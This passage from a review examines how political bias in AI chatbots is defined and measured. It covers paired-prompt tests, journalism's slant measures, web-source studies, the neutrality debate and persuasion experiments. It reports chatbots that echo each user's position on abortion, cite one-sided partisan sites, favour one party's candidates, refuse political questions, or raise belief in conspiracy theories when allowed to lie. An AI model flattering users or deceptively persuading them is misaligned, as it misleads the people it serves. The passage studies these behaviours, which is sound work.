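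Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has published the best-known test of this kind. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, spread over nine types of task. Some prompts ask for an argument, a persuasive essay, a story or a joke. Others ask what research supports a position, or whether the model would support it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on three measures:

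- Even-handedness is the share of pairs in which both replies are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. Three full paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for its rival would fail.
- "Opposing perspectives" is close to a both-sides share, the share of a model's answers that contain arguments from both sides of a dispute. It also gives credit for caveats and expressions of uncertainty.
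- The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines.

The grader gives a probability for each judgment, and Anthropic counts anything above 0.5 as a yes. On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic regards the top four as about equal.

The shares for opposing perspectives were far lower, at 46% for Opus 4.1, 35% for Sonnet 4.5, 34% for Grok 4 and 31% for Llama 4. (Anthropic first gave Sonnet's figure as 28% and corrected it eleven days later.) Someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want the opposing case in it, so a low share is not obviously a fault. Grok 4 almost never refused, while Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of the time, Opus 4.1 5% and Llama 4 9%.

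Because a Claude model was grading Claude models, Anthropic had two other models repeat part of the grading. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Opus 4.1 on 94% of pairs and with GPT-5 on 92%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time. The overall scores that Sonnet and GPT-5 gave the models also correlated well, at 0.86 for even-handedness, 0.76 for opposing perspectives and 0.82 for refusals. This agreement suggests that the grading is consistent, but graders that learned from similar text could make the same mistakes.

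The two graders, Claude and GPT-5, disagreed most about Llama 4. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair when one reply said only that the issue was complex, or when one side got a visibly more persuasive answer. Claude marked such pairs as failures. Llama's very low score therefore depends partly on how strictly the grader interprets "similar".

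Anthropic lists several other limits. The prompts mostly concern current US politics, and each tests a single reply to a short request. Every pair counts equally, regardless of how much the public cares about the topic. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one, and system prompts can noticeably change the result. Adding more criteria would lower every model's score, so the 95% depends on the criteria Anthropic chose.

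The headline percentage also doesn't show which side a model favours, and neither does the survey score of Santurkar and colleagues. A model whose failures all favour the left can score the same as one whose failures split evenly between left and right, yet only the first fits Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition of bias.

Later Claude models have scored at least as well. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards*, from April 2026, gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes it as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. In October 2026 Anthropic reported 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). That machine-run site also tested Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 36 pairs of its own, using a judge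 from outside Anthropic, and the models passed between 34 and 36. This test is too small to confirm the 99% figure, since a model with a true rate of 90% would occasionally pass all 36 pairs. Anthropic's test also can't distinguish well between models that already score 99%.

The mix of tasks may not resemble what people ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, policy or social issues. People used Claude to follow the news, research policy and learn about candidates. Only about 0.01% of conversations included a request for advice on how to vote. Questions about where a candidate stands on an issue have right answers, so for much of this use, equal error rates may matter more than equally good essays.

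### The same standards for both countries

Paired prompts are a weaker test of bias the more the two requests differ. A speech for the death penalty and a speech against it need different arguments, so some difference in quality may come from the material. *Poli-Bias* reduces this problem by keeping the facts fixed and swapping only the names of two countries, so the country whose armed forces commit an act in one version is the target in the other. Its 61 scenarios cover war crimes, genocide, aggression, crimes against humanity and violations of maritime law. They are all set in the future so that none coincides with a real event in the training data. The models had to classify the act under international law, rate its severity, defend the aggressor or defend the target.

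The design also has a control group, which Anthropic's test lacks. Of the 32 country pairs, 16 involve recent armed conflict or serious tension, such as Russia and Ukraine. The other 16 are the controls, which are either fictional or, like France and Germany, have had no notable recent conflict with each other. Two long answers always differ somewhat, and the controls measure how much they differ when politics has little to do with it. Claude Opus 4.5 judged each pair of answers twice, in both orders, and scored the differences in framing, severity, argument, legal standards and attribution of responsibility. The total score runs from 0, for equal treatment, to 15.

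All seven open models treated the countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls. Their average unevenness scores for those countries ranged from 2.87 to 4.96, exceeding their control scores by between 0.50 (Google's Gemma-4-31B) and 2.11 (Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B). Arguments often differed in depth even for invented countries, so those differences are poor evidence of political bias. Differences in framing are better evidence, because they increased the most over the controls in six of the seven models. China and Taiwan had the highest average score of any pair, at 5.33, and the two Qwen models were especially uneven on scenarios involving China.

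Part of the gap arises because models sometimes accept the task for one country but not the other. In 22% of the politically charged pairs, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario as factually wrong for only one of the two countries. Excluding refusals and rejected scenarios lowered its score from 4.96 to 3.27. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score, partly because it often refused both versions. A model can treat people equally by refusing everyone, so a score like this needs to be read alongside the refusal rate.

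The judging was fairly reliable. A second judge, from a different developer, gave higher scores but ranked the models almost identically, and hiding the countries' names from the judges made little difference. On randomly chosen pairs, Claude agreed with two human annotators nearly as well as they agreed with each other, but it agreed with them less on pairs the researchers had picked for being contentious.

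The results are harder to interpret because an invasion of one country by another may be plausible while the reverse is far-fetched. When the researchers explicitly told the models to accept the scenario, the scores of both Qwen models and MiniMax-M2.7 fell. Some of the unevenness therefore reflects the models' estimates of what is likely to happen. Those estimates could be a relevant reason to question a scenario, but they don't justify applying a different legal standard once the facts are given.

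### Does the idea of discrimination fit political views?

Researchers developed the fairness criteria with traits such as race and sex in mind, and some laws on AI bias use the same idea of discrimination. But people choose their political views and not their race, and political views, unlike race, include claims about the world.

Whether people choose their political views matters less than it may seem. Anti-discrimination rules commonly protect religion, which people can leave, and few people can drop a political conviction at will. It is also unclear why a model should give people worse answers because they chose their views.

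The more serious difficulty is that political disputes involve questions of fact as well as value. Evidence can settle a factual question, such as whether executions deter murder, though that one is difficult. A value question, such as whether some murderers deserve to die, also depends on what people think matters, and there is a good case for serving both sides of it equally well. But when two factual claims conflict, the strength of the evidence is a relevant reason to treat them differently, so doing so is not discrimination under Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition.

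Unequal evidence creates much the same problem for paired prompts as unequal base rates do for the filter. Anthropic's grader checks whether the evidence in the two replies is similarly strong. If research strongly favours one side, honest replies to "What research backs this up?" will differ in strength, and the pair may fail. A chatbot could still pass by padding the weak case or holding back part of the strong one. A tester needs to know something about the evidence to tell whether an uneven pair is a sign of bias. In its guidelines, Anthropic asks Claude to give the best case for "most viewpoints" and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. This wording allows for some uneven pairs, but someone has to decide which viewpoints fall outside "most".

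Defenders of equal treatment can reply that they are concerned with how people are treated. A librarian who thinks a reader's politics are foolish still finds the book as quickly as for anyone else. A chatbot could likewise owe every user equal effort, respect and accuracy while disagreeing with some of them about the facts. Someone sure that executions deter murder could expect a competent speech for the death penalty if they asked for one, and a truthful answer if they asked about deterrence.

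Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, turns a version of this idea into a test. On a controversial topic, as many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve. Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, calls this "maximum equal approval". It is a kind of demographic parity, with readers' approval as the outcome, and has a familiar drawback. Suppose 80% of the left and 60% of the right approve of one draft, while 55% of each approve of the only alternative. The alternative better meets the equality condition, although fewer people on each side think it is fair.

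Equal service also requires that a user's identity not change the substance of the answer. *Poli-Bias* tested this by having users state their nationality. The answers often changed, but the net shift towards the user's own country was small and statistically significant for only one of the seven models. GPT failed more clearly on abortion, where Timoneda found that it adopted each user's position. The answer depended on who was asking, so it was not counterfactually fair. It would probably also fail Stray's test, which requires people on both sides to approve of the same answer.

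## Bias as slanted selection: what journalism means by the word

A chatbot that gave every user the same answer would treat them equally, but the answer could still favour one side. A newspaper can do the same, since all its readers get the same text. Critics of journalism look for this slant in what the writer chose to include, how much space each part got and which words described it.

### Two true stories about a rent cap

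Imagine a city that capped rent increases a year ago. Its housing office now reports that rents rose by 2%, compared with 7% the year before, and that evictions fell by a tenth. Builders applied for permits for 900 new homes, down from 1,200. One newspaper runs this story:

> Rents are rising far more slowly a year after the city stepped in to protect tenants. The average rent went up by 2%, compared with 7% the year before, and evictions fell by a tenth. "I would have had to move away," said a nurse who has rented the same flat for nine years. A landlords' association opposes the cap.

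Its rival runs another:

> Plans for new homes have slumped a year after the city imposed price controls on landlords. Builders applied for 900 permits, down from 1,200. "We're taking our money elsewhere," said a developer who had planned a block of 80 flats. A tenants' union supports the cap.

Neither story contains a false statement, but readers of the first will probably think the cap worked, and readers of the second that it backfired. Suppose permits also fell by a quarter in neighbouring cities without a cap, and neither paper mentions this. The omission matters most in the second story, which leads readers to blame the cap without stating that it caused the fall.

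D'Alessio and Allen distinguished three kinds of media bias in *Media Bias in Presidential Elections* (2000). Gatekeeping bias is a preference for stories from one side. The first newspaper would show this bias if it never ran anything about the fall in permits. Coverage bias concerns how much space each side gets, and both stories give the opposing group one short sentence. Statement bias concerns how favourable the coverage is. "Stepped in to protect tenants" praises the cap, while "imposed price controls" criticises it.

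In *Framing* (1993), the political scientist Robert Entman defined framing an event as selecting some aspects of it and making them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a certain definition of the problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. In the first story, the problem is high rents and the remedy is the cap. In the second, the problem is a shortage of homes, the apparent cause is the cap, and the obvious remedy is to repeal it. Neutral wording would not remove this difference. "Rents rose by 2%" and "permits fell to 900" contain no loaded words, but opening with one rather than the other changes which problem the story is about.

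The best argument for this definition is that selection can mislead people even when fact-checking finds nothing wrong. Readers can look up a statement they doubt, but they won't know to look for a fact they have never seen. A critic who uses this definition still has to decide how much room each side deserves. An even split is a poor general rule because it can lead to false balance, in which two sides get equal room although the evidence strongly favours one.

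### Measuring slant in the news

A presidential election is the easiest case, because it has two main candidates and roughly equal coverage is a plausible standard. D'Alessio and Allen combined 59 quantitative studies of US presidential campaigns since 1948. They found no significant bias in newspapers as a whole and almost none in news magazines. Television network news had small coverage and statement biases, which they thought probably didn't matter. Individual newspapers could still be biased, however, because papers that favour opposite parties cancel each other out in the average.

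Someone also has to judge whether a story is favourable, and partisans on both sides tend to see the same report as hostile to their own side. Economists have therefore looked for measures that don't rely on anyone's impression of the text.

Groseclose and Milyo (2005), in *A Measure of Media Bias*, compared how often news outlets cited think tanks and other policy groups with how often members of Congress cited them in speeches. The lobbying group Americans for Democratic Action scores members' votes from 0 (conservative) to 100 (liberal), and the method places news outlets on the same scale. If there were only two think tanks and a newspaper cited the more liberal one twice as often as the other, the newspaper would get the score at which a member of Congress would be expected to cite them in the same ratio. The full model covers about 200 groups and allows for some being popular with everyone.

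Of the 20 outlets in the study, 18 scored to the left of the average member of Congress. The exceptions were the *Washington Times* and Fox News's *Special Report*.

The main objection is that reporters and politicians cite think tanks for different reasons. A politician usually wants support for a position, while a reporter may want a statistic, or a spokesperson for each side. If liberal groups happened to produce more of the research that reporters need, a newspaper would look liberal for using it. The method can also misplace the groups. It put the American Civil Liberties Union near the centre, largely because Republicans had quoted its opposition to a campaign-finance bill. The result also depends on a reference point, as statistical bias does. A more liberal Congress would have made the same newspapers look more conservative.

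Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, studied wording instead. From the 2005 record of Congress they picked 1,000 phrases that one party used much more than the other. For example, Republicans tended to say "death tax" where Democrats said "estate tax". For each phrase p, they estimated a line, a + by, that relates how often a member of Congress used the phrase to y, the Republican share of the presidential vote in that member's district or state. A newspaper's slant is the value of y that best fits its own phrase frequencies, f:

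slant = Σ bₚ(fₚ − aₚ) / Σ bₚ²

A high value means the newspaper's language resembles that of members of Congress from strongly Republican places. Across more than 400 US daily newspapers, readers' political preferences explained about a fifth of the variation in slant, and the owner's identity explained far less. This is evidence against the idea that owners impose their politics on local papers, though most of the variation remains unexplained.

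Critics of the phrase measure say it confuses slant with subject matter. A newspaper near the Mexican border will print "illegal immigration" more often than one in Maine, whatever its politics. Quoting a Republican senator also adds Republican phrases to a story, even if the story criticizes the senator. And the measure compares newspapers with politicians, so it can't show what a fair newspaper would look like.

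Neither measure would detect much slant in the two rent stories, because the stories cite no think tanks and may contain no phrases typical of a party. Both measures would also miss the omitted fact about the neighbouring cities, because they count only what a newspaper has printed.

### The stories nobody ran

Gatekeeping bias is the hardest kind to measure for the same reason. Suppose a newspaper runs 30 stories about misconduct by party A's politicians and 10 about misconduct by party B's. If reporters could have written 60 stories about A and 20 about B, the paper ran half of each. If they could have written 30 about each, it ran every story about A and a third of those about B. The printed newspaper is the same in both cases, but only the second case involves gatekeeping bias.

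To tell them apart, a critic would need a list of every story the newspaper might have run, and nobody can write that list. It would have to include events no reporter heard about and leads an editor dropped after one phone call. Critics would also disagree about what counts as one story, since a long scandal could be one item or fifty. Partial lists exist, such as each party's press releases, but the parties have already selected what goes into them. The filter for false posts raised a similar problem, since unequal flag rates meant little without the base rates, but in that case someone could in principle check every post.

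### From the newsroom to the chatbot

A chatbot's answer involves the same choices as a news story. If someone asks whether the rent cap worked, the answer may mention permits or leave them out. It may put rents first or permits first, speak of "protecting tenants" or "price controls", and cite a tenants' union or a builders' association. A chatbot also has more material to select from than a newspaper does, because that material includes the whole training text and, if the chatbot can search, the web.

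A newspaper prints one version of a story, but a researcher can ask a chatbot the same question hundreds of times. If the neighbouring cities appear in 40 answers out of 100, the researcher knows that the model can produce this fact but often leaves it out. Together, the answers give a partial list of the facts the model could have included, though the list will miss any fact that the model always omits.

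OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) presents a test that comes fairly close to an editor's idea of bias. It describes bias that comes from one-sided framing or selective evidence, "even when individual facts are correct". The test has about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral version is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal version includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins with the claim that the country is being invaded.

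A language model, GPT-5 thinking, grades the answers on five axes:

| Axis | What counts as bias | Closest meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one legitimate view or omitting others, when the user hasn't asked for one side | Slant |
| User escalation | Repeating and amplifying the political stance in the question | Slant |
| Personal political expression | Presenting political opinions as the model's own | Partly slant |
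| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint, beyond disagreeing about facts | Equal treatment |
| Political refusals | Declining a political question without a valid reason | Equal treatment |

Asymmetric coverage is the same thing as coverage bias. User escalation is a form of framing, because the chatbot adopts the user's definition of the problem and strengthens it. Personal political expression is harder to classify. Newsrooms usually keep opinion out of news reports, so a reporter who expressed one there could be accused of bias. But a columnist can state an opinion openly and still give a fair account of the other side, so expressing an opinion need not involve slanted selection.

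User invalidation and political refusals concern how the chatbot treats the person asking. They are relevant to equal treatment if they happen more often to one side, but OpenAI's grader penalises them whether or not they do. The statistical sense of bias is mostly absent, because none of the axes compares the chatbot's opinions with the public's.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, two older models, and says that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. A 30% cut from those scores would be 0.03 or 0.04 points, since the older models were already near the bottom of the scale. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero either, which suggests that scores within a few hundredths of zero are a poor measure of real bias.

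The results for each type of question are more informative than the average. Neutral and slightly slanted questions produced little or no bias, while charged ones produced a moderate amount. Charged liberal questions affected the answers more than charged conservative ones did. When bias appeared, it mostly took the form of personal opinions, asymmetric coverage or escalation, which are all bias in the journalistic sense. These results warrant caution because OpenAI wrote the standard, and GPT-5 thinking was both the grader and one of the models tested.

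OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. OpenAI acknowledges that this figure depends heavily on how rare political questions are. Most responses are about topics such as recipes, code or homework, where political bias is unlikely. If 1% of responses were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean bias in 1% of the political ones. If only 0.1% were political, it would mean bias in 10% of them. OpenAI doesn't give the political share, so readers can't work out the rate of bias among political responses.

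These results are more than a year old. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the US midterms, refers to the same evaluation but gives no new scores. Several generations of models have since replaced GPT-5.

### Summaries of a known set of articles

The missing list is less of a problem when a model summarises articles the tester supplied. For *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) built a dataset of 181 news events, each with three to nine articles. Every event had at least one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning publisher, as rated by AllSides, a company that classifies news outlets by their politics. They asked 13 open models to combine the articles into summaries.

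In one test, the models received equal numbers of left, centre and right articles in random order. If the summaries had kept these proportions, each leaning would have made up a third of the result. Huang and colleagues estimated the actual shares with a classifier, a program trained to recognise political leaning in news text. These four models show the range:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
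| Articles supplied | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 38% | 5% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 54% | 7% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 27% | 22% | 51% |

In all 13 models, the centre's share fell to between 4 and 22%, and the right's share was above a third. The right's share is surprising, given that models lean left on many questionnaires. The largest Gemma 3 model had the most right-leaning summaries, while Debevc and colleagues found that the largest model in that family gave mostly left-libertarian answers on the Political Compass.

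The shares are weaker evidence than they look, because each article's label comes from AllSides' rating of its publisher, regardless of its content, while a classifier scores the text of each summary. If the classifier rarely scores any text as centrist, the centre would seem to disappear even from a perfect summary. Running the same classifier on the original articles would show how much of the shift comes from the models. The differences between models are more trustworthy, since the same classifier scored all their summaries. It is fairly safe to conclude that Gemma's largest model produced more right-sounding summaries than Qwen's smallest one did from the same kind of material.

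Huang and colleagues also counted how many of the people, places and organisations named in the articles appeared in the summaries, a rough test of gatekeeping. To test for statement bias, they checked whether the tone towards the most frequently mentioned names had changed. The order of the articles did not significantly affect any of the measures. Instructions to be fair improved some measures, depending on the model, but had little effect on tone. In all three model families, these instructions also led to summaries that mentioned fewer of the names. Human writers may make a similar trade-off when they try hard to sound balanced, leaving out details that belong to only one side's account.

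Even here, the list of available material is complete only for events that all three political groups of outlets covered, because Huang and colleagues excluded the rest. It therefore omits stories that only left-leaning or only right-leaning outlets chose to run, where the outlets' own gatekeeping would be easiest to see. The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

### Which websites a chatbot cites

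OpenAI left web search out of its test because separate systems find and select the sources. This is a large omission for current politics, because a model's training ends well before an election and anything recent about the candidates has to come from web pages.

Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, followed this process in five models. On each of the 18 days before the 2026 midterms, they asked every model the same open question about all 35 Senate races, and collected more than 15,750 answers. A model makes its first choice when it writes its search queries, before it has read anything. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and concentrated on positions. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth were to the candidates' campaign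 sites. Claude almost never cited either and relied mostly on news.

Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when they answered the same question on the same day. All five had the same web to choose from, so at least some of the choices must come from the systems themselves. But models can select different sources without favouring different parties. An answer full of polls leaves out information that voters need, and it may do so equally for both candidates.

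NPR found a clearer partisan pattern. Huo's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) reported that ChatGPT drew on a network of sites of unknown origin that pose as local newspapers, while Google's products did not promote them. ChatGPT cited at least one article from the network in 19 responses, about half of those in NPR's test, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026). Ten of the sites each promoted a single Democrat in a competitive House race.

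In one test question, NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in Michigan's 4th district care about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, said that he had the most detailed published plan, and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. The *Beacon* had published 16 stories, all about McCann. The statement about the plan may well be true, but a site that exists to publish material about one candidate will make that candidate's plans look detailed. ChatGPT reproduced that advantage in its ranking, wording and choice of source. Nothing in the test suggests that OpenAI intended this. Slant in the journalistic sense doesn't require intent, because the reader gets the same one-sided selection either way.

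Other chatbots have picked up conservative material. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch report on a test by the research studio Convovo, which made models name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%, alongside nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. The conservative sources may have influenced those choices, but Grok may also have searched for pages that suited a choice it was already likely to make.

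A list of sources can also mislead. In Miyazaki and Thompson's study, the news outlet that Grok used most was the *New York Times*, which Groseclose and Milyo had placed well to the left of Congress. Anyone who applied Groseclose and Milyo's citation method to Grok's news sources alone might have expected Grok to favour Democrats. Miyazaki and Thompson asked a more open question than Convovo did, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they are a good reason to check what an answer takes from a source before drawing conclusions from the source's name.

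Poor sources and partisan sources are also separate problems. Duncan and Schaul (2026) report in *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* that, in tests by the *Washington Post*, ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief, a small site that AI agents compile, in 22% of its election answers. Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. Relying heavily on one tiny site is risky even if the site favours nobody, because its mistakes will spread to a large share of the answers. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which four chatbots failed on accuracy, bias or source selection in 90% of their answers about elections. Nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error, but the 90% figure combines all three problems and so doesn't show how many answers were slanted.

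The best evidence on where slant enters an answer comes from real users' accounts. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states just before the midterms. ChatGPT answered the same questions four times on each user's account, twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Repeating each setting showed how much answers differ by chance. Two AI judges from different companies rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without being told whether memory was on.

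With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by a tenth of a standard deviation, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The effect is small, and the analysis is preliminary. ChatGPT made outright recommendations in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone, and concluded that the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasise. A tester who checked only for loaded words and partisan websites would probably have missed the slant.

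That finding applies only to the effect of memory. The audit compared two settings of ChatGPT, so it would not reveal a tendency to cite the *Kalamazoo Beacon* that was equally strong in both.

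## The view that political neutrality is impossible or the wrong aim

Each of the three definitions assumes that an unbiased answer could exist, even if no chatbot gives one. Some researchers deny this, and others think developers shouldn't aim for one. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) defend the first view in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it, although some come closer than others.

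### The impossibility argument

The argument starts from the claim that nobody can address a political topic without taking some kind of position. Even the wish to be neutral rests on values such as tolerance and civility, a point drawn from the political philosopher John Rawls. A chatbot that lays out the cases for and against the death penalty has already assumed that the question is open to civil debate. A moderate position isn't neutral either, since a policy such as keeping the death penalty only for the worst murders has its own supporters and opponents.

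Fisher and colleagues argue that silence isn't neutral either, because inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. In an international conflict, for example, neutrality often benefits the more powerful country. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses every question about the rent cap leaves voters with whatever the better-funded campaign has told them.

The last philosophical argument is that neutrality is hard to verify. The consequences of an answer are uncertain, and nobody can fully know the intentions behind it. Fisher and colleagues also argue on technical grounds that training text and human raters introduce biases, and that a model neutral on average can still give a particular user a one-sided reply because its answers vary at random.

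The point about the middle is sound, and a good reason not to treat the centre of a questionnaire as neutral. It is a weaker objection to equal treatment, because a chatbot can write equally good speeches for abolishing and for keeping the death penalty without taking a position between them. The argument about checking also leaves out this option, which a tester can check by comparing the responses to paired prompts, without knowing the consequences or the intentions. The tester still has to judge the quality of the speeches, but people who disagree about the death penalty could agree on much of that.

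Fisher and colleagues themselves mention a form of neutrality that may be possible, which philosophers call neutrality of justification. A rule is neutral in this sense if the reasons for it don't assume that one way of life is better than another. A developer could defend a rule of presenting both sides out of respect for users who disagree, without taking a position on executions. People who reject tolerance would not accept that defence. The impossibility argument therefore works best against neutrality between all values, which few critics of chatbots ask for.

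### Eight approximations

From another philosopher, Joseph Raz, Fisher and colleagues take the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They propose eight ways to approximate it, each with a cost:

| Approximation | What it involves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to answer | Useful information, such as what a person's rights are |
| Avoidance | Offering related facts without answering | Clarity, and the chosen facts may still hint at a view |
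| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting every reasonable viewpoint | Brevity, with a risk of false balance |
| Output transparency | Labelling a one-sided answer as one-sided | Impartiality |
| Uniform neutrality | Giving all users the same answer | Personal advice |
| Reflective neutrality | Matching each user's own politics | Exposure to opposing views |
| System transparency | Documenting the system's general leanings | Impartiality |
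| Neutrality through diversity | Having many systems with different leanings | Consistency, since users meet contradictory answers |

Some of these conflict with each other. Fisher and colleagues write uniform neutrality as

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

where M is the system, x is the question, and K and L are two sets of background information, for example about two users. This closely resembles counterfactual fairness. Reflective neutrality requires the answers to differ whenever the users' politics do. GPT, which adopted each user's position on abortion in Timoneda's study, would meet that standard. It is hard to see why telling everyone that they are right should count as a kind of neutrality at all.

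The formula for diversity has a different weakness. It requires the variance of the systems' answers to exceed a threshold, but variance measures only how spread out the answers are, so ten chatbots ranging from the moderate left to the far left could meet the requirement.

Fisher and colleagues also tested which approximations models were using, which required deciding in advance what kind of response each question deserved. They wanted a direct answer to questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4o gave one 65% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 8% of the time and presented several viewpoints in 69% of cases, which they counted as too cautious. Many people would share that judgment, but it depends on treating those rights as settled. GPT-4o also labelled the responses, including its own, so its good result should be treated with some caution.

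*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) reaches a similar compromise. Senior experts agreed on a flowchart that sorts requests by type, with different editorial rules for each. A response can receive a verdict of "approximate neutrality", and the paper doesn't present its rules as the only or best definition of neutrality.

People can often rank two answers without having a perfect one to compare them with. Supporters and opponents of the rent cap could agree that an answer covering both rents and permits is fairer than one covering only rents, even if they would never agree on how many sentences each should get. This is a reply to a possible objection that nobody can approximate an ideal that doesn't exist.

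### Neutrality as having no effect on opinion

A tester could also judge a chatbot by its effect on users rather than by its text. On this view, a chatbot is neutral if talking to it doesn't change people's political opinions. The tester can survey users before and after a conversation, and doesn't need to locate the political middle or decide which viewpoints are reasonable.

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) found that chatbots could fail this test without being told to persuade. While Joe Biden was still the presumptive Democratic presidential candidate, they had 695 registered US voters discuss Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo over five exchanges. Another 240 voters in a control group wrote down their thoughts instead. Before and after the conversation, the voters divided 100% between the two candidates to show how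 they leaned.

Biden's average share rose from 50.8% to 52.4%. If each participant had voted for the candidate they leaned towards, Biden's lead would have grown from 0.7 to 4.6 points. Compared with the control group, the three models added 1.5 to 2.3 points to Biden's share. Voters who had been evenly split moved most, to 54.2% for Biden. Llama 3 was the most openly pro-Biden model but moved Trump supporters least. Some Trump supporters became firmer in their views after hearing views they considered left-wing. The experiment couldn't show whether the shifts would last until election day, and all three models are now long out of date.

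Later experiments were far larger, but most of them told the models to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue with nearly 77,000 British adults about 707 issues. The average conversation moved opinion by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. In a follow-up on GPT-4o a month later, 36 to 42% of the effect remained. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, but it made some models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims under this instruction, compared with 78% under others.

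Models have since become more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared models with professional canvassers and world championship debaters across almost 19,000 conversations. The models were more persuasive even when the experts chose their topics and prepared in advance. After coaching, the experts could match a model only when it was limited to human speed and message length. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured whether people went on to sign petitions, and found that conversations with models can also affect behaviour.

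These studies probably exaggerate how much chatbots change people's views in everyday use, where nobody assigns people to a debate. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of strong AI persuasion outside studies.

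An ordinary lean works more like Kalla's hidden condition than like a staged debate, so it probably changes few minds. It could still matter in a close election if most chatbots leaned the same way. But even a large effect wouldn't settle whether a chatbot was biased, because people sometimes should change their minds.

Stray argues that if a developer trained a model to have no effect, treating every shift in users' voting intentions as an error, the model would learn to stop people from changing their minds. Suppose a user opposes the rent cap because permits for new homes fell by a quarter. The fact that permits fell just as much in neighbouring cities might weaken that opposition, so the training would make the model less likely to mention it. The model might also lie or argue against the user's doubts. Stray compares this with a known problem in which a robot penalised for any change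 to its surroundings also resists changes that people make.

On Stray's account, a shift towards Biden is therefore not by itself evidence of bias. The shift may be welcome if good arguments caused it, but not if the chatbot left out important information or perspectives. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them.

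Success at persuasion doesn't show which of these took place. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with nearly 4,000 Americans who were unsure about them. When allowed to lie, the models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and the truth had no consistent advantage. Models told to give only accurate information were much worse at promoting the theories.

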